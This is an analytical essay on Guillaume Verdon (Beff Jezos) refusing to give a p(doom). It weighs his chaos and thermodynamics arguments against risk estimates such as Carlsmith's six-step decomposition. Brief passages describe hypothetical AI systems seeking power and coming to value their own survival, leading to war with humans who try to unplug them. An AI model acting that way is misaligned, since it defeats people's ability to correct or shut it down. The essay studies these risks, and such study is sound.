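# Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos) on rejecting p(doom) estimates

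## Who Guillaume Verdon is and what he has said about p(doom)

Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist and entrepreneur who co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The movement holds that technological progress, including artificial intelligence, should go as fast as possible. Since 2023, people in and around AI have been asking one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Company heads and Turing Award winners have answered with percentages. Verdon declines to give one. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023, "I don't have a p(doom)," and no figure from him is known from before or since.

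### From quantum computing to Beff Jezos

Verdon began in theoretical physics. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says that as a young man he wanted to find the few equations that describe the universe, so he studied black holes. He gave this up when he came to think that people would get further by building machines to help them perceive and predict the world. That led him to quantum machine learning, the attempt to run learning algorithms on quantum computers so that they can find patterns in matter that an ordinary computer cannot represent efficiently. He helped start TensorFlow Quantum, Google's software for this work, and later worked at X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

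The prospect of useful quantum computers kept receding, and Verdon left. In 2022 he and Trevor McCourt founded Extropic, which designs AI chips that use the random thermal fluctuations in electronics, which conventional chips spend energy suppressing. The company announced $14.1 million in seed funding in December 2023. In 2026 Verdon said he hoped the technology would provide ten thousand times more intelligence per watt. He therefore has a financial and professional stake in the growth of AI, though that doesn't determine whether his arguments are right.

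The pseudonymous account dates from his time at X. Verdon told the story again in 2026 on Manifold, the podcast of Michigan State University physicist Steve Hsu, in the episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He said his work was secret, he felt watched, and he wanted strangers to judge his ideas without knowing his job. He chose a play on Jeff Bezos's name so that people would connect him with Amazon rather than Google. After long conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, several people wrote a first e/acc blog post in May 2022. In July 2022, Verdon and another anonymous writer, @bayeslord, published a fuller set of notes on the movement's principles, which use thermodynamics to argue for growth. The notes spread quickly, and investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan adopted the e/acc label.

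On December 1, 2023, Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos. Its reporters had compared recordings of Verdon's talks with the voice in the account's audio sessions, and a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match. Forbes defended the disclosure as a matter of public interest. Verdon learned of the story when the reporters contacted his investors. He confirmed it but has objected to the disclosure ever since, arguing that anonymous speech keeps powerful institutions in check.

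Before the disclosure, the evidence of what Verdon thinks came mostly from the Jezos account. He told Manifold that X rewarded strong agreement and strong disagreement, so opinion on any topic settled at two extremes. He used the account to take the extreme opposite to the prevailing worry about AI, whatever his own position was. He called Jezos an "instrumental character" and said he could post a hundred times a day in that voice, but he kept nuance for long conversations. An offhand post about doom is therefore weaker evidence of his view than an answer he gave at length under his own name, as he did in several interviews from December 2023 onward.

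### What the question asks

The "p" stands for probability. The expression goes back at least to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk. It remained insider shorthand until 2023, when the release of GPT-4 and public warnings from senior researchers brought it into newspapers.

P(doom) can refer to several different probabilities. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King lists some of them: the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance that people die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board), and the chance that they die soon after someone builds superintelligence. The last two are conditional probabilities, which can be very different from unconditional ones. If someone thinks superintelligence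 has a 40% chance of arriving this century and a 25% chance of causing extinction if it does, their chance of extinction this century, ignoring other causes, is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. That person could honestly give either 25% or 10% as their p(doom).

A p(doom) estimate depends as much on which outcome counts as doom as on the period it covers. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, says in its *List of p(doom) values* that the term most often refers to AI taking over from humanity, but it also counts an AI-designed bioweapon killing a large part of the population, or a nuclear war set off by AI. In 2023, the researcher Paul Christiano gave a probability of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% for human extinction. Either figure could defensibly be quoted as his p(doom). The computer scientist Scott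 Aaronson gave a range of 5 to 50% in the autumn of 2026, and said the figure depended on the definition of doom.

The most cited figures come from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. It asked AI researchers how likely AI was to lead, within 100 years, to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers that raised the mean to 14.4%.

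Some prominent estimates from 2026 are higher or cover a shorter period. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. In October Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI institute, gave an estimate of 50% if someone builds superintelligence. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger's covers ten years and Irving's depends on superintelligence being built. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against direct comparison for this reason.

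A respondent can deal with the ambiguity by asking what the questioner means. In February 2026, Liron Shapira, host of the debate programme Doom Debates, asked the streamer Destiny for a p(doom). Destiny first asked whether the question meant the destruction of the whole planet, what period it covered, and whether it was limited to AI. Destiny then gave a probability of under 1% that no humans would be left, from any cause, in the next hundred years.

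Fridman asked Verdon about the probability that AI "eventually kills all or most humans". This definition sets no time limit, but it requires mass death. A permanent dictatorship resting on control of AI would not count, however bad, as long as most people survived. It might well count under the AI Impacts wording. The difference matters more for Verdon than for most people, because a dictatorship of that sort is what he says he fears.

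### The record from 2023 to 2026

The earliest notable debate took place in September 2023, three months before Forbes disclosed Verdon's name. Shapira debated Beff Jezos, Bayeslord and other accelerationists in an X Space, and published the recording on December 30, 2025. In its introduction, Doom Debates (2025) attributes to the e/acc side the view that superintelligence is "unlikely to disempower humanity", because that would break the rule that speeding up technology always has the highest expected value. This is an opponent's summary of a group's view and gives no percentage, so it doesn't establish Verdon's own estimate. No 2023 X post from the Beff Jezos account giving a zero or near-zero figure has been found.

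The Fridman interview came out on December 29, 2023, four weeks after the Forbes article. Fridman asks about p(doom) just before the one-hour mark, and Verdon's reply lasts about three minutes. He calls p(doom) "a very sloppy calculation", says that people who offer one focus on the frightening futures and neglect the others, and argues that the world is too chaotic for anyone to forecast that precisely. He then says outright that he doesn't have a p(doom).

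Fridman pressed him, suggesting that one could still reason about the matter philosophically, from human nature and the history of nuclear weapons, without pretending to do mathematics. Verdon answered that the concentration of AI power in a few companies and the government "has a much higher likelihood in my Bayesian inference" than fears that come from science fiction. Bayesian inference means starting with an initial probability, called a prior, and revising it as evidence comes in. Verdon also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he asks doomers, his dismissive word for people who think AI catastrophe likely, to lay out the chain of events leading to doom and give each step a probability. Very often, he said, one of the steps turns out to be physically impossible or highly unlikely.

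Within a few minutes of refusing to give a number, Verdon ranked two risks by probability and called steps in other people's scenarios improbable. Earlier in the same interview, he said the "most likely" future was one in which humans augment themselves with AI. It is fair to ask whether he can consistently make these judgments while refusing to give a number.

Verdon's next major opponent was Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who thinks catastrophe is very likely. Their debate appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk on February 3, 2024. In November of that year, Leahy put his p(doom) above 90%. Verdon is not known to have given a figure in the debate.

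In December 2024 he spoke to the libertarian magazine Reason about open-source AI, competition with China, the incoming Trump administration and a proposed "Second Amendment for AI", a right to own the means of running it. The interview, Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, has fifteen chapters, none of them on p(doom). The closest is a late chapter on whether AI will make humans irrelevant, which is a different worry from whether they will survive.

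By the time of the Manifold interview, published in July 2026, Verdon had moved from attacking the estimate to attacking the habit of thinking about doom at all. He spoke at a conference in Berkeley, among many of the people he was criticising. Hsu asked what he says to someone at a party who fears that AI will kill everyone. Verdon joked about anxiety disorders, then said that outcome would be much less likely if people stopped thinking about it. He again compared probabilities without giving a figure.

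He also told Manifold that people and machines could end up at war. He thinks present systems have little or no interest in their own survival, but that this could become dangerous if it changes while some humans are set on unplugging them and bombing data centres. He said he was trying to avoid such a war, which implies that he does not think its probability is zero.

### Refusing a number, giving a tiny one, and rejecting the question

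On the available evidence, Verdon has never given a p(doom), so there is no basis for attributing one to him. PauseAI's p(doom) list does not include him. His comparisons don't imply a number either. He says concentrated power is much more likely than an AI massacre, which is consistent with probabilities of 40% and 5%, but also with 1% and 0.001%. He also claims that worrying raises the risk, but this doesn't establish how high the risk was to begin with.

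People understandably assume Verdon means "practically none", because several of those around him or on his side of the argument have said that. Andreessen, who once called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", had put the probability at 0% by March 2024. In April 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it at less than 0.01% and said an asteroid was more likely to wipe humanity out. Critics can dispute LeCun's estimate, and anyone can use it in a calculation: with some eight billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of everyone dying still comes to 800,000 expected deaths. Verdon's refusal to give an estimate leaves critics no figure to use in this way. It doesn't support optimists' low estimates either, because the claim that no one can work out the probability is no more a reason for 0.01% than for 20%.

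Others reject the question because it has no definite content. This is at least part of King's complaint: until somebody specifies the outcome, the period and the conditions, two people comparing their p(doom)s may be talking about different events. A more specific question would solve this, and Destiny's exchange with Shapira suggests that agreeing on one takes about half a minute. Verdon could have asked Fridman what "eventually" meant, or whether a surviving but enslaved humanity would count. Instead he accepted the question as asked and objected to estimating the probability, saying the system was "far too chaotic for anybody to have an accurate estimate". In making that objection, he grants that AI killing most people has some likelihood but denies that he or anyone else can know what it is.

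## Why he says the probability cannot be calculated

Verdon gave Fridman several reasons for refusing to give a p(doom). Some are arguments that nobody can compute the number, while others are criticisms of the people who offer one. He said that fear biases these people and that their scenarios stop being convincing when someone asks for a probability at each step.

### Adding up every future

Verdon thinks the probability of doom is very hard to estimate because the space of possible futures is so large. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that to calculate it properly, you could model the world as a Markov process, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. You would follow every possible path and add up the probabilities of those that end in doom. Verdon called this a "stochastic path integral", a term from physics.

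Listing the paths one by one would indeed be hopeless, but there is often a shortcut. Suppose the world has only three states: the present unsettled one, doom, and lasting safety, in which the danger has passed for good. Each year there is a 1% chance of moving to doom, a 4% chance of moving to lasting safety and a 95% chance of staying put. Doom could come in the first year, the second, the third or any later one, so infinitely many paths lead to it. Their probabilities are 0.01, 0.95 × 0.01, 0.95² × 0.01 and so on, and they add up to

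0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.01 / 0.05 = 20%.

That sum covers every future the model allows, which matches the "eventually" in Fridman's question. The same model puts the probability of doom within ten years at 20% × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 8%.

None of this gives a p(doom) for the real world, because the 1% and the 4% are invented. If the yearly chance of doom is 2% instead, the answer rises from 20% to 0.02/0.06, or 33%. If lasting safety is unattainable, doom is certain eventually, however small the yearly risk. Nobody has measured these rates, and the real ones would change with the technology. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire without listing every way one might start, because it has records of many houses, but there are none of other civilisations building superintelligence. So Verdon is right that no one can calculate p(doom) the way an insurer calculates a premium,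 but the reason is the missing data, and the number of possible futures has little to do with it.

### Oversampling the frightening futures

Verdon also thinks people who estimate p(doom) imagine a skewed sample of futures. He argues that evolution favoured ancestors who noticed threats, so people tend to imagine frightening outcomes, and more neurotic people do this "all day every day" while believing their sample is fair. He says they fail to normalise, meaning they don't weigh the bad futures against all the dull and good ones. If someone imagines ten futures and eight are catastrophes, that doesn't make the probability of catastrophe 80%.

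The economist Tyler Cowen has made a similar argument without the biology, in a passage the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten. Cowen thinks people grow more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future, because destruction is easier to describe than the way a society holds together. Talking mostly with worried people may have a similar effect. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote that the people he talked to most about the subject were far more worried than average, and that he expected this to distort his own thinking.

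A bias is normally a reason to correct an estimate rather than reject it, just as you would subtract two degrees from a thermometer that reads two degrees high. Correcting a p(doom) would require knowing the size of the bias, which Verdon did not give Fridman. People can also be biased towards playing down a danger, for instance when it comes from work they enjoy or profit from. And Verdon himself called treating the unknown as dangerous "a good heuristic for survival", so it is odd for him to hold it against people who fear an unknown technology.

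### Chaos, weather and climate

His most technical argument is about chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting conditions grows exponentially:

error after time t = starting error × e^(λt)

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which the error grows. As Verdon put it, "a bit of fuzz becomes a lot of fuzz." If λ is 1 per day, an error of one millionth of a quantity grows as large as the quantity itself in ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 days. A measurement a thousand times more precise would delay this by only about seven days.

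He applies this to the future of civilisation but gives no exponent for it, and without one we can't use the formula to work out whether forecasts fail after a week or after a century. A deeper problem is that the error stops growing once the forecast is no better than a random pick from the conditions the system usually produces, and a forecaster may still know a lot about those conditions. Anyone can predict that January in Montreal will be colder than July, even though no one can say today whether it will snow there on a particular day the winter after next. Climate scientists can likewise project average temperatures decades ahead, because the averages depend far more on things like sunlight and greenhouse gases than on today's winds. Carlsmith gives a hotter climate and a bigger economy as examples of reasonable forecasts.

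People who expect doom often argue that superintelligence is predictable in this broad way. A reader illustrates the argument in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a LessWrong post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, the reader says, but after an hour it almost certainly will have decayed. The reader adds that a person who can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish can still be sure it will win.

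These examples show that an outcome can be forecast even when the details are chaotic. They don't show that anyone has such a forecast for AI, because the forecasts in the examples rest on measured half-lives and Stockfish's long record of beating people. The main question is whether human survival is more like the climate, which small accidents barely affect, or the track of a storm, which they can change. Small accidents won't matter much if commercial and technical pressures push AI towards much the same result whichever company leads, but they will matter a great deal if survival depends on whether one engineer notices a fault on a particular afternoon. Even then, uncertainty about the details is an ordinary reason to give a probability instead of a flat prediction, as people do with a coin toss.

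In the same answer, Verdon makes a broad forecast himself when he says that physics is the only prior anyone has and that it favours systems that grow. If chaos ruled out every long-range forecast, it would rule out that one too.

His other example is Google's 2019 quantum supremacy experiment, and he says he was in the room when the team ran the simulations. The team applied random sequences of operations to 53 quantum bits and read out strings of 53 zeros and ones. There are about nine quadrillion possible strings, and calculating the probability of any particular one was very hard for a conventional computer. Verdon cites this as a case where even the biggest supercomputer can't estimate the probabilities.

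Yet physicists know the overall statistics of such a system very well. In an ideal run, about 37% of the strings have an above-average probability, about 5% have more than three times the average, and the first digit is a one almost exactly half the time. The team used such statistics to check that the machine was working. "AI kills all or most humans" covers a vast number of detailed histories, so it is more like a question about the first digit than about a single string. The comparison still doesn't yield a p(doom), because physicists get their 50% from a theory of random circuits and there is no comparable theory of civilisations.

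### The stock market and the forecasting record

Verdon's last point about chaos was that if people could estimate the likelihood of futures that well, they would be very rich from trading. But to make money in the stock market, a trader has to be more accurate than the prices other traders have already set. A weather forecaster who says "30%" on a hundred days and sees rain on thirty of them is forecasting well, but may have nothing to trade on. Extinction is also hard to bet on, since no one would be left to collect. His challenge has little force against a range as wide as 5 to 50%, though it works better against someone who insists that the figure is 37% and certainly not 25%.

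Forecasters' track records are better evidence of their skill than their wealth is. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, including experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with what happened.

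Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. On all the resolved questions together, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

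Verdon could fairly cite these results, because skilled people misjudged AI only three years ahead and a p(doom) often covers decades. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the results don't show whose p(doom) to trust. In a separate project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. But the mistakes about AI in the tournament don't support optimism, because AI advanced faster than the forecasters expected.

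### A probability for each step

More than two years before the Fridman interview, Carlsmith had given a probability for each step, as Verdon demands. He asked whether power-seeking AI systems would, by 2070, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He split the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

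| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
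| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5%, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the steps, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. That instability is good evidence for Verdon's complaint that these calculations are sloppy. But none of the six steps is obviously "unphysical", the fault Verdon says he often finds. The 40% steps, which concern how hard it is to control AI systems and how well societies can recover from a disaster, are the most doubtful. In his answer to Fridman, Verdon didn't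 say whose scenarios he had in mind or which steps he had found impossible.

Some of the most worried people think this method makes the risk look too small. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI points out that people like to sound reasonably unsure about each step, so they give it something like 50%. Six such steps multiply to 1/64, or about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares also thinks the later steps should have very high probabilities, because if the first few have already happened, some common cause is probably driving all of them. His own quick figures for Carlsmith's six steps came to about 69%.

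Soares then applied the same method to survival. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers are competent about safety. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. Soares used these figures, which he did not endorse, to show that the answer depends heavily on whether one multiplies the conditions for survival or those for catastrophe.

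Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen, so their probabilities should be multiplied, as with a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought the case for doom had at least two or three separate parts, and his own three-step version also gave about 5%. He doubted that humanity needed all three of the conditions in Soares's argument to survive. Carlsmith has the stronger argument on whether to multiply at all, since AI must exist before it can disempower anyone. Soares's objection is still a good reason to distrust a low probability reached by multiplying middling guesses.

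The same dispute came up again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and multiplied five steps to reach a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, objected that such a list can leave out whole routes to disaster. The blogger had given a separate 8% to people misusing AI, about three times the 2.6%. Harms also showed that careless multiplication can exaggerate a risk. For example, a 1% chance of extinction each year compounds over a century to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

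Verdon isn't alone in finding the case for doom hard to pin down. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to". That is a fair description of the field, since Carlsmith and Soares agree on the danger but differ more than tenfold on its probability. But a critic can still say which number in Carlsmith's list is wrong.

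### Why uncertainty is not safety

The danger could be large even if nobody can calculate p(doom). Alexander, who was answering Cowen rather than Verdon, calls it the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. His example is a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. No one could calculate the chance that it would kill us, and no sensible person would find that reassuring. *Response to Tyler Cowen* adds that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic.

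Past cases don't settle the matter, because people can choose which ones to count. Scott Alexander gives two examples on Astral Codex Ten. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, by his count, a more intelligent human species has wiped out and replaced an earlier one, which suggests a risk near 100%. Alexander's own estimate is 33%. He also says that someone with no information about a claim should give it 50%, which is less convincing. If you divide the future into doom and everything else, that rule gives doom 50%. If you divide it into doom, stagnation and flourishing, the same rule seems to give doom a third. Ignorance doesn't support a high number any better than a low one, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* contains the matching complaint against people who are worried,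 "You only appeal to uncertainty."

Verdon doesn't commit the crude form of the fallacy. He never told Fridman that AI must be safe because the future is unpredictable. But in the same answer he said that people should accelerate, and that recommendation depends on some view of the risk. As Carlsmith observes, people's actions express bets about the future even when they make no forecast. Suppose a delay would mean giving up one unit of benefit but would remove the risk of losing fifty. Delay is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 2%, so anyone who rejects it is acting as if the probability is lower. Verdon thinks delay would mean giving up far more than that. If it meant giving up ten units, the threshold would rise to 20%, but he would still have to believe that the risk is below it, or that delay would do nothing to reduce it.

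He also makes judgments that his chaos argument would rule out, such as ranking concentrated power as a greater risk than an AI massacre. In his defence, a ranking needs less information than a number. But it still needs some information about both outcomes, and if chaos hides the likelihood of an AI massacre, it ought to hide the likelihood of an AI dictatorship too. Verdon answers that history provides evidence of what people do with too much power. That is a reasonable way to argue, and people who give a p(doom) argue the same way.

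### Whether a rough number is worth having

Some people who take the danger very seriously dislike being asked for a p(doom) as much as Verdon does. In a 2026 LessWrong dispute, one critic called p(doom) a dumb meme. The critic agreed with Isaac King that people mean different things by "doom", and added that a bare probability makes the outcome sound like the weather when it depends on what people decide to do. Harms similarly objects that someone who expects governments to ban superintelligence may report a low p(doom), and a listener may conclude that no ban is necessary.

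Liron Shapira, who asks nearly all his guests on Doom Debates for their p(doom), replied in the same dispute that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests, he said, either get stuck on what a probability is or give a figure like 0.1%. Shapira found a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and the policy analyst Dean Ball much easier to follow once Tegmark had said above 90% and Ball below 0.1%. He thinks the answer carries only about one bit of information, but an important one. *In partial defence of p(doom)* makes the same case for asking people who work at AI companies, because someone who says less than 1% needs a different conversation from someone who says 80%.

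A rough estimate does not require a sum over all possible futures. Verdon could have told Fridman that his figure was under 1%, or between 1% and 20%, without claiming the precision he objects to.

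## What he argues from instead: growth, human replacement and self-fulfilling fear

Verdon argues from the laws of physics, the one prior he accepts, instead of from a p(doom). He thinks these laws favour systems that capture energy and grow. He concluded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the future will statistically be "better and grander", and that people should speed up growth because slowing down works against the way matter behaves. He told Manifold much the same in 2026, adding that people who argue only in words can easily hide a bad prior in their argument.

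### From a dividing bacterium to the e/acc notes

Verdon credits the physics to Jeremy England, who worked at MIT when he published it. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, calculated the least heat that a living thing must give off to copy itself. Imagine a bacterium in warm broth that divides after 20 minutes. The reverse could happen in principle, with one of the two cells crumbling back into the food it grew from, but the odds against it are astronomical. England showed that the less likely the reversal is, the more entropy (roughly, disorder) the division has to produce on average:

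heat released ÷ temperature + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(1 ÷ probability of reversal)

Entropy here is in units of Boltzmann's constant. The result holds for a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature and whose microscopic motions could also run in reverse. If something outside drives the system, the driving has to look the same forwards and backwards in time.

This is the minimum heat a molecule must release, and a higher minimum can be a handicap. England estimated that a certain RNA molecule, which doubles every hour and takes about four years to decay, must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole each time it copies itself. The reaction supplies about 10. DNA is far more durable, so copying it equally fast would require at least 16, more than the same reaction could supply. England thought this might help explain why life began with RNA.

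Other physicists have examined the result. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's relation by another route and cautiously concluded that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) mentions that some think England's generalised second law is unnecessary because the traditional accounting of entropy already covers open systems. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) rejects using the bound to set limits on how fast replicators grow and decay.

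A later paper comes closer to what Verdon needs, because it compares two possible futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a system that starts in one condition and could end up in either of two others, A or B. Their formula for the relative likelihood is, in simplified notation:

ln(P_A ÷ P_B) = ΔS + ln(R_A ÷ R_B) + ΔQ − ΔF

P_A and P_B are the probabilities of reaching each outcome in a given time, and R_A and R_B are the probabilities of going back from each outcome to the start. ΔS is how much more internal entropy A has than B. ΔQ is how much more heat the system gives off on average on the way to A than on the way to B, in units of temperature, and ΔF corrects for fluctuations in that heat. The formula assumes that the driving has gone on long enough that the details of the starting arrangement no longer affect the system, and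 that the system spreads almost evenly over the arrangements belonging to each outcome. The averages cover only the typical paths.

Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that paths better at acquiring free energy (energy available to do work) and dissipating heat "are exponentially more likely". The word "exponentially" comes from this formula. If A gives off eight more units of heat than B and everything else is equal, A is e⁸, or about 3,000, times more likely. Verdon left out the condition that everything else is equal, and often it isn't. If A is also 90,000 times harder to undo than B, A is 30 times less likely than B under the formula. High barriers on the way to an outcome have this effect because they make it hard to reach as well as hard to leave.

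The exact law behind this relates the probability of a path to that of its reversal. A path that gives off ten units of heat is about 22,000 times more likely than the same path run backwards, but the law doesn't determine how likely it is compared with a different path. Perunov and colleagues go further with their hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, arguing for a general tendency towards states that form through unusually reliable absorption and dissipation of energy. They illustrate it with simple models of random hopping, which are very different from economies.

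In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord treat the hypothesis as settled and apply it to everything from evolution to capitalism. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They describe evolution as a special case of this, and intelligence as a faster version of evolution that finds patterns useful for getting resources. They call companies and states "meta-organisms" that compete for those resources, and describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to where civilisation can use them. They conclude that effective accelerationism follows the "will of the universe".

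Applying this formula to civilisation in place of a p(doom) would require much the same calculation that Verdon says nobody can do. Perunov and colleagues admit that finding the reversal probabilities would take complete knowledge of every transition the system can make, and that with it one might as well simulate the whole system. Restricting the formula to typical paths makes the heat easier to measure but does not remove the reversal probabilities.

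### Whether physics argues against slowing down

Physics might still support a looser claim, that life has tended to spread and use more energy and will probably go on doing so. That forecast is reasonable, though the history of life supports it better than England's formulas do. It is harder to derive advice from it. If growth were as unavoidable as falling, no regulator could stop it and no movement would need to help it along. Verdon did compare thermodynamics to gravity on the Lex Fridman Podcast, but he also said that civilisation isn't on "stiff rails" and that his claim concerns averages. People could therefore slow growth, and whether that would be wise depends on ordinary considerations rather than thermodynamics.

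Verdon's main ordinary reason is competition. He told Manifold "Accelerate or die", meaning that a group that slows down will lose its place to one that doesn't. This is a serious argument against one country pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a pause that everyone joins. Verdon thinks China and America would both secretly break such a pause, and that enforcing it would require a dangerous amount of central power.

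His other reason comes from the biologist Ronald Fisher. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* cite Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If all the members are equally fit, selection can't raise the average. Verdon and Bayeslord argue that regulation reduces variety and so slows improvement. Steve Hsu objected on Manifold that worried people would happily accept variety as long as the risk of something terrible for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that you can't keep the variety while minimizing that risk, because disruptive inventions come from the same extremes.

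Sometimes they do, but selection improves a population when its failures die and the rest carry on. San Francisco can lose a thousand start-ups and end up richer as a result. Fisher's theorem gives no reason to run an experiment that kills everybody, because nobody would be left to carry on.

### Growth without humans

Suppose Verdon is right that growth is very likely, and give it a probability of 95%. The chance of losing humanity is then

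0.95 × (1 − chance that humans survive growth) + 0.05 × (chance of losing humanity without growth)

The first part alone gives a minimum for p(doom). That minimum is about 1% if humans have a 99% chance of surviving growth, and 47.5% if they have a 50% chance. Greater confidence in growth doesn't narrow this range. With a 50% chance of survival, raising the probability of growth to 100% increases the minimum to 50%.

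Verdon would say that this understates the danger of stagnation. He told Fridman that the options "are to grow or die", and his example on Manifold was a stagnant civilisation that can't deflect an asteroid. If stagnation is always fatal, the total risk is about 6% when the chance of surviving growth is 99%, and 52.5% when it is 50%. Suppose a cautious policy lowers the chance of growth from 95% to 90% but raises the chance of surviving growth from 50% to 60%. The total risk then falls from 52.5% to 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10, or 46%, even though stagnation is fatal. But if the chance of surviving growth was already 99%, the same policy raises the total risk from about 6% to at least 10%, because it makes stagnation more likely. Whether to accelerate therefore depends on how likely humans are to survive growth, which is close to the number Verdon declines to estimate.

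Most proposals to slow down also involve delays far shorter than the time between large asteroid impacts. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens perhaps once in a hundred million years, so waiting ten years would add a risk of about one in ten million. Verdon's argument is much stronger against giving up advanced technology permanently than against delaying it.

Life has spread for more than three billion years while the great majority of species have died out, so the growth of life as a whole doesn't ensure that any particular species survives. Physics doesn't determine which species matter, either. Perunov and colleagues remark that blue whales and phytoplankton thrive in the same ocean, and that it is meaningless to ask which is fitter there. England wrote that self-replication exists only relative to an observer who has decided what counts as a copy. An observer who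 counts people and one who counts energy-capturing machines could apply the same equations to the same planet and reach opposite conclusions about whether what they care about survived.

Verdon prefers to measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as reaches the Earth in sunlight, and a Type II civilisation uses as much as the Sun's whole output. He likes the scale because energy is objective and hard to fake, unlike happiness or money. But a civilisation of machines with no people in it scores the same as a civilisation of people if both use the same power. A future that uses more power is then "better and grander" almost by definition, because the scale doesn't count anything that got worse as power use rose.

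### What he would count as doom

This raises the question of whether Verdon would regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They describe Beff as a post-humanist who thinks consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. They also predict that people will one day see attachment to the human form as they now see the belief that the Sun circles the Earth. In a post quoted by Reason, Jezos promises a "conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". The post is less serious than the notes and partly a joke, since Verdon told Fridman that e/acc members sometimes do "cult-like things" for fun.

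Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, drew the harshest conclusion in December 2023, just after Forbes disclosed Verdon's name. He argued that Beff Jezos favoured actions that Jezos himself thought would probably kill everyone, and considered that outcome good. Mowshowitz estimated that only roughly 15% of self-described e/acc supporters held that view. Eliezer Yudkowsky wondered what he and Jezos could even debate, since as far as he could see, they agreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes and disagreed only about whether the outcome was terrible.

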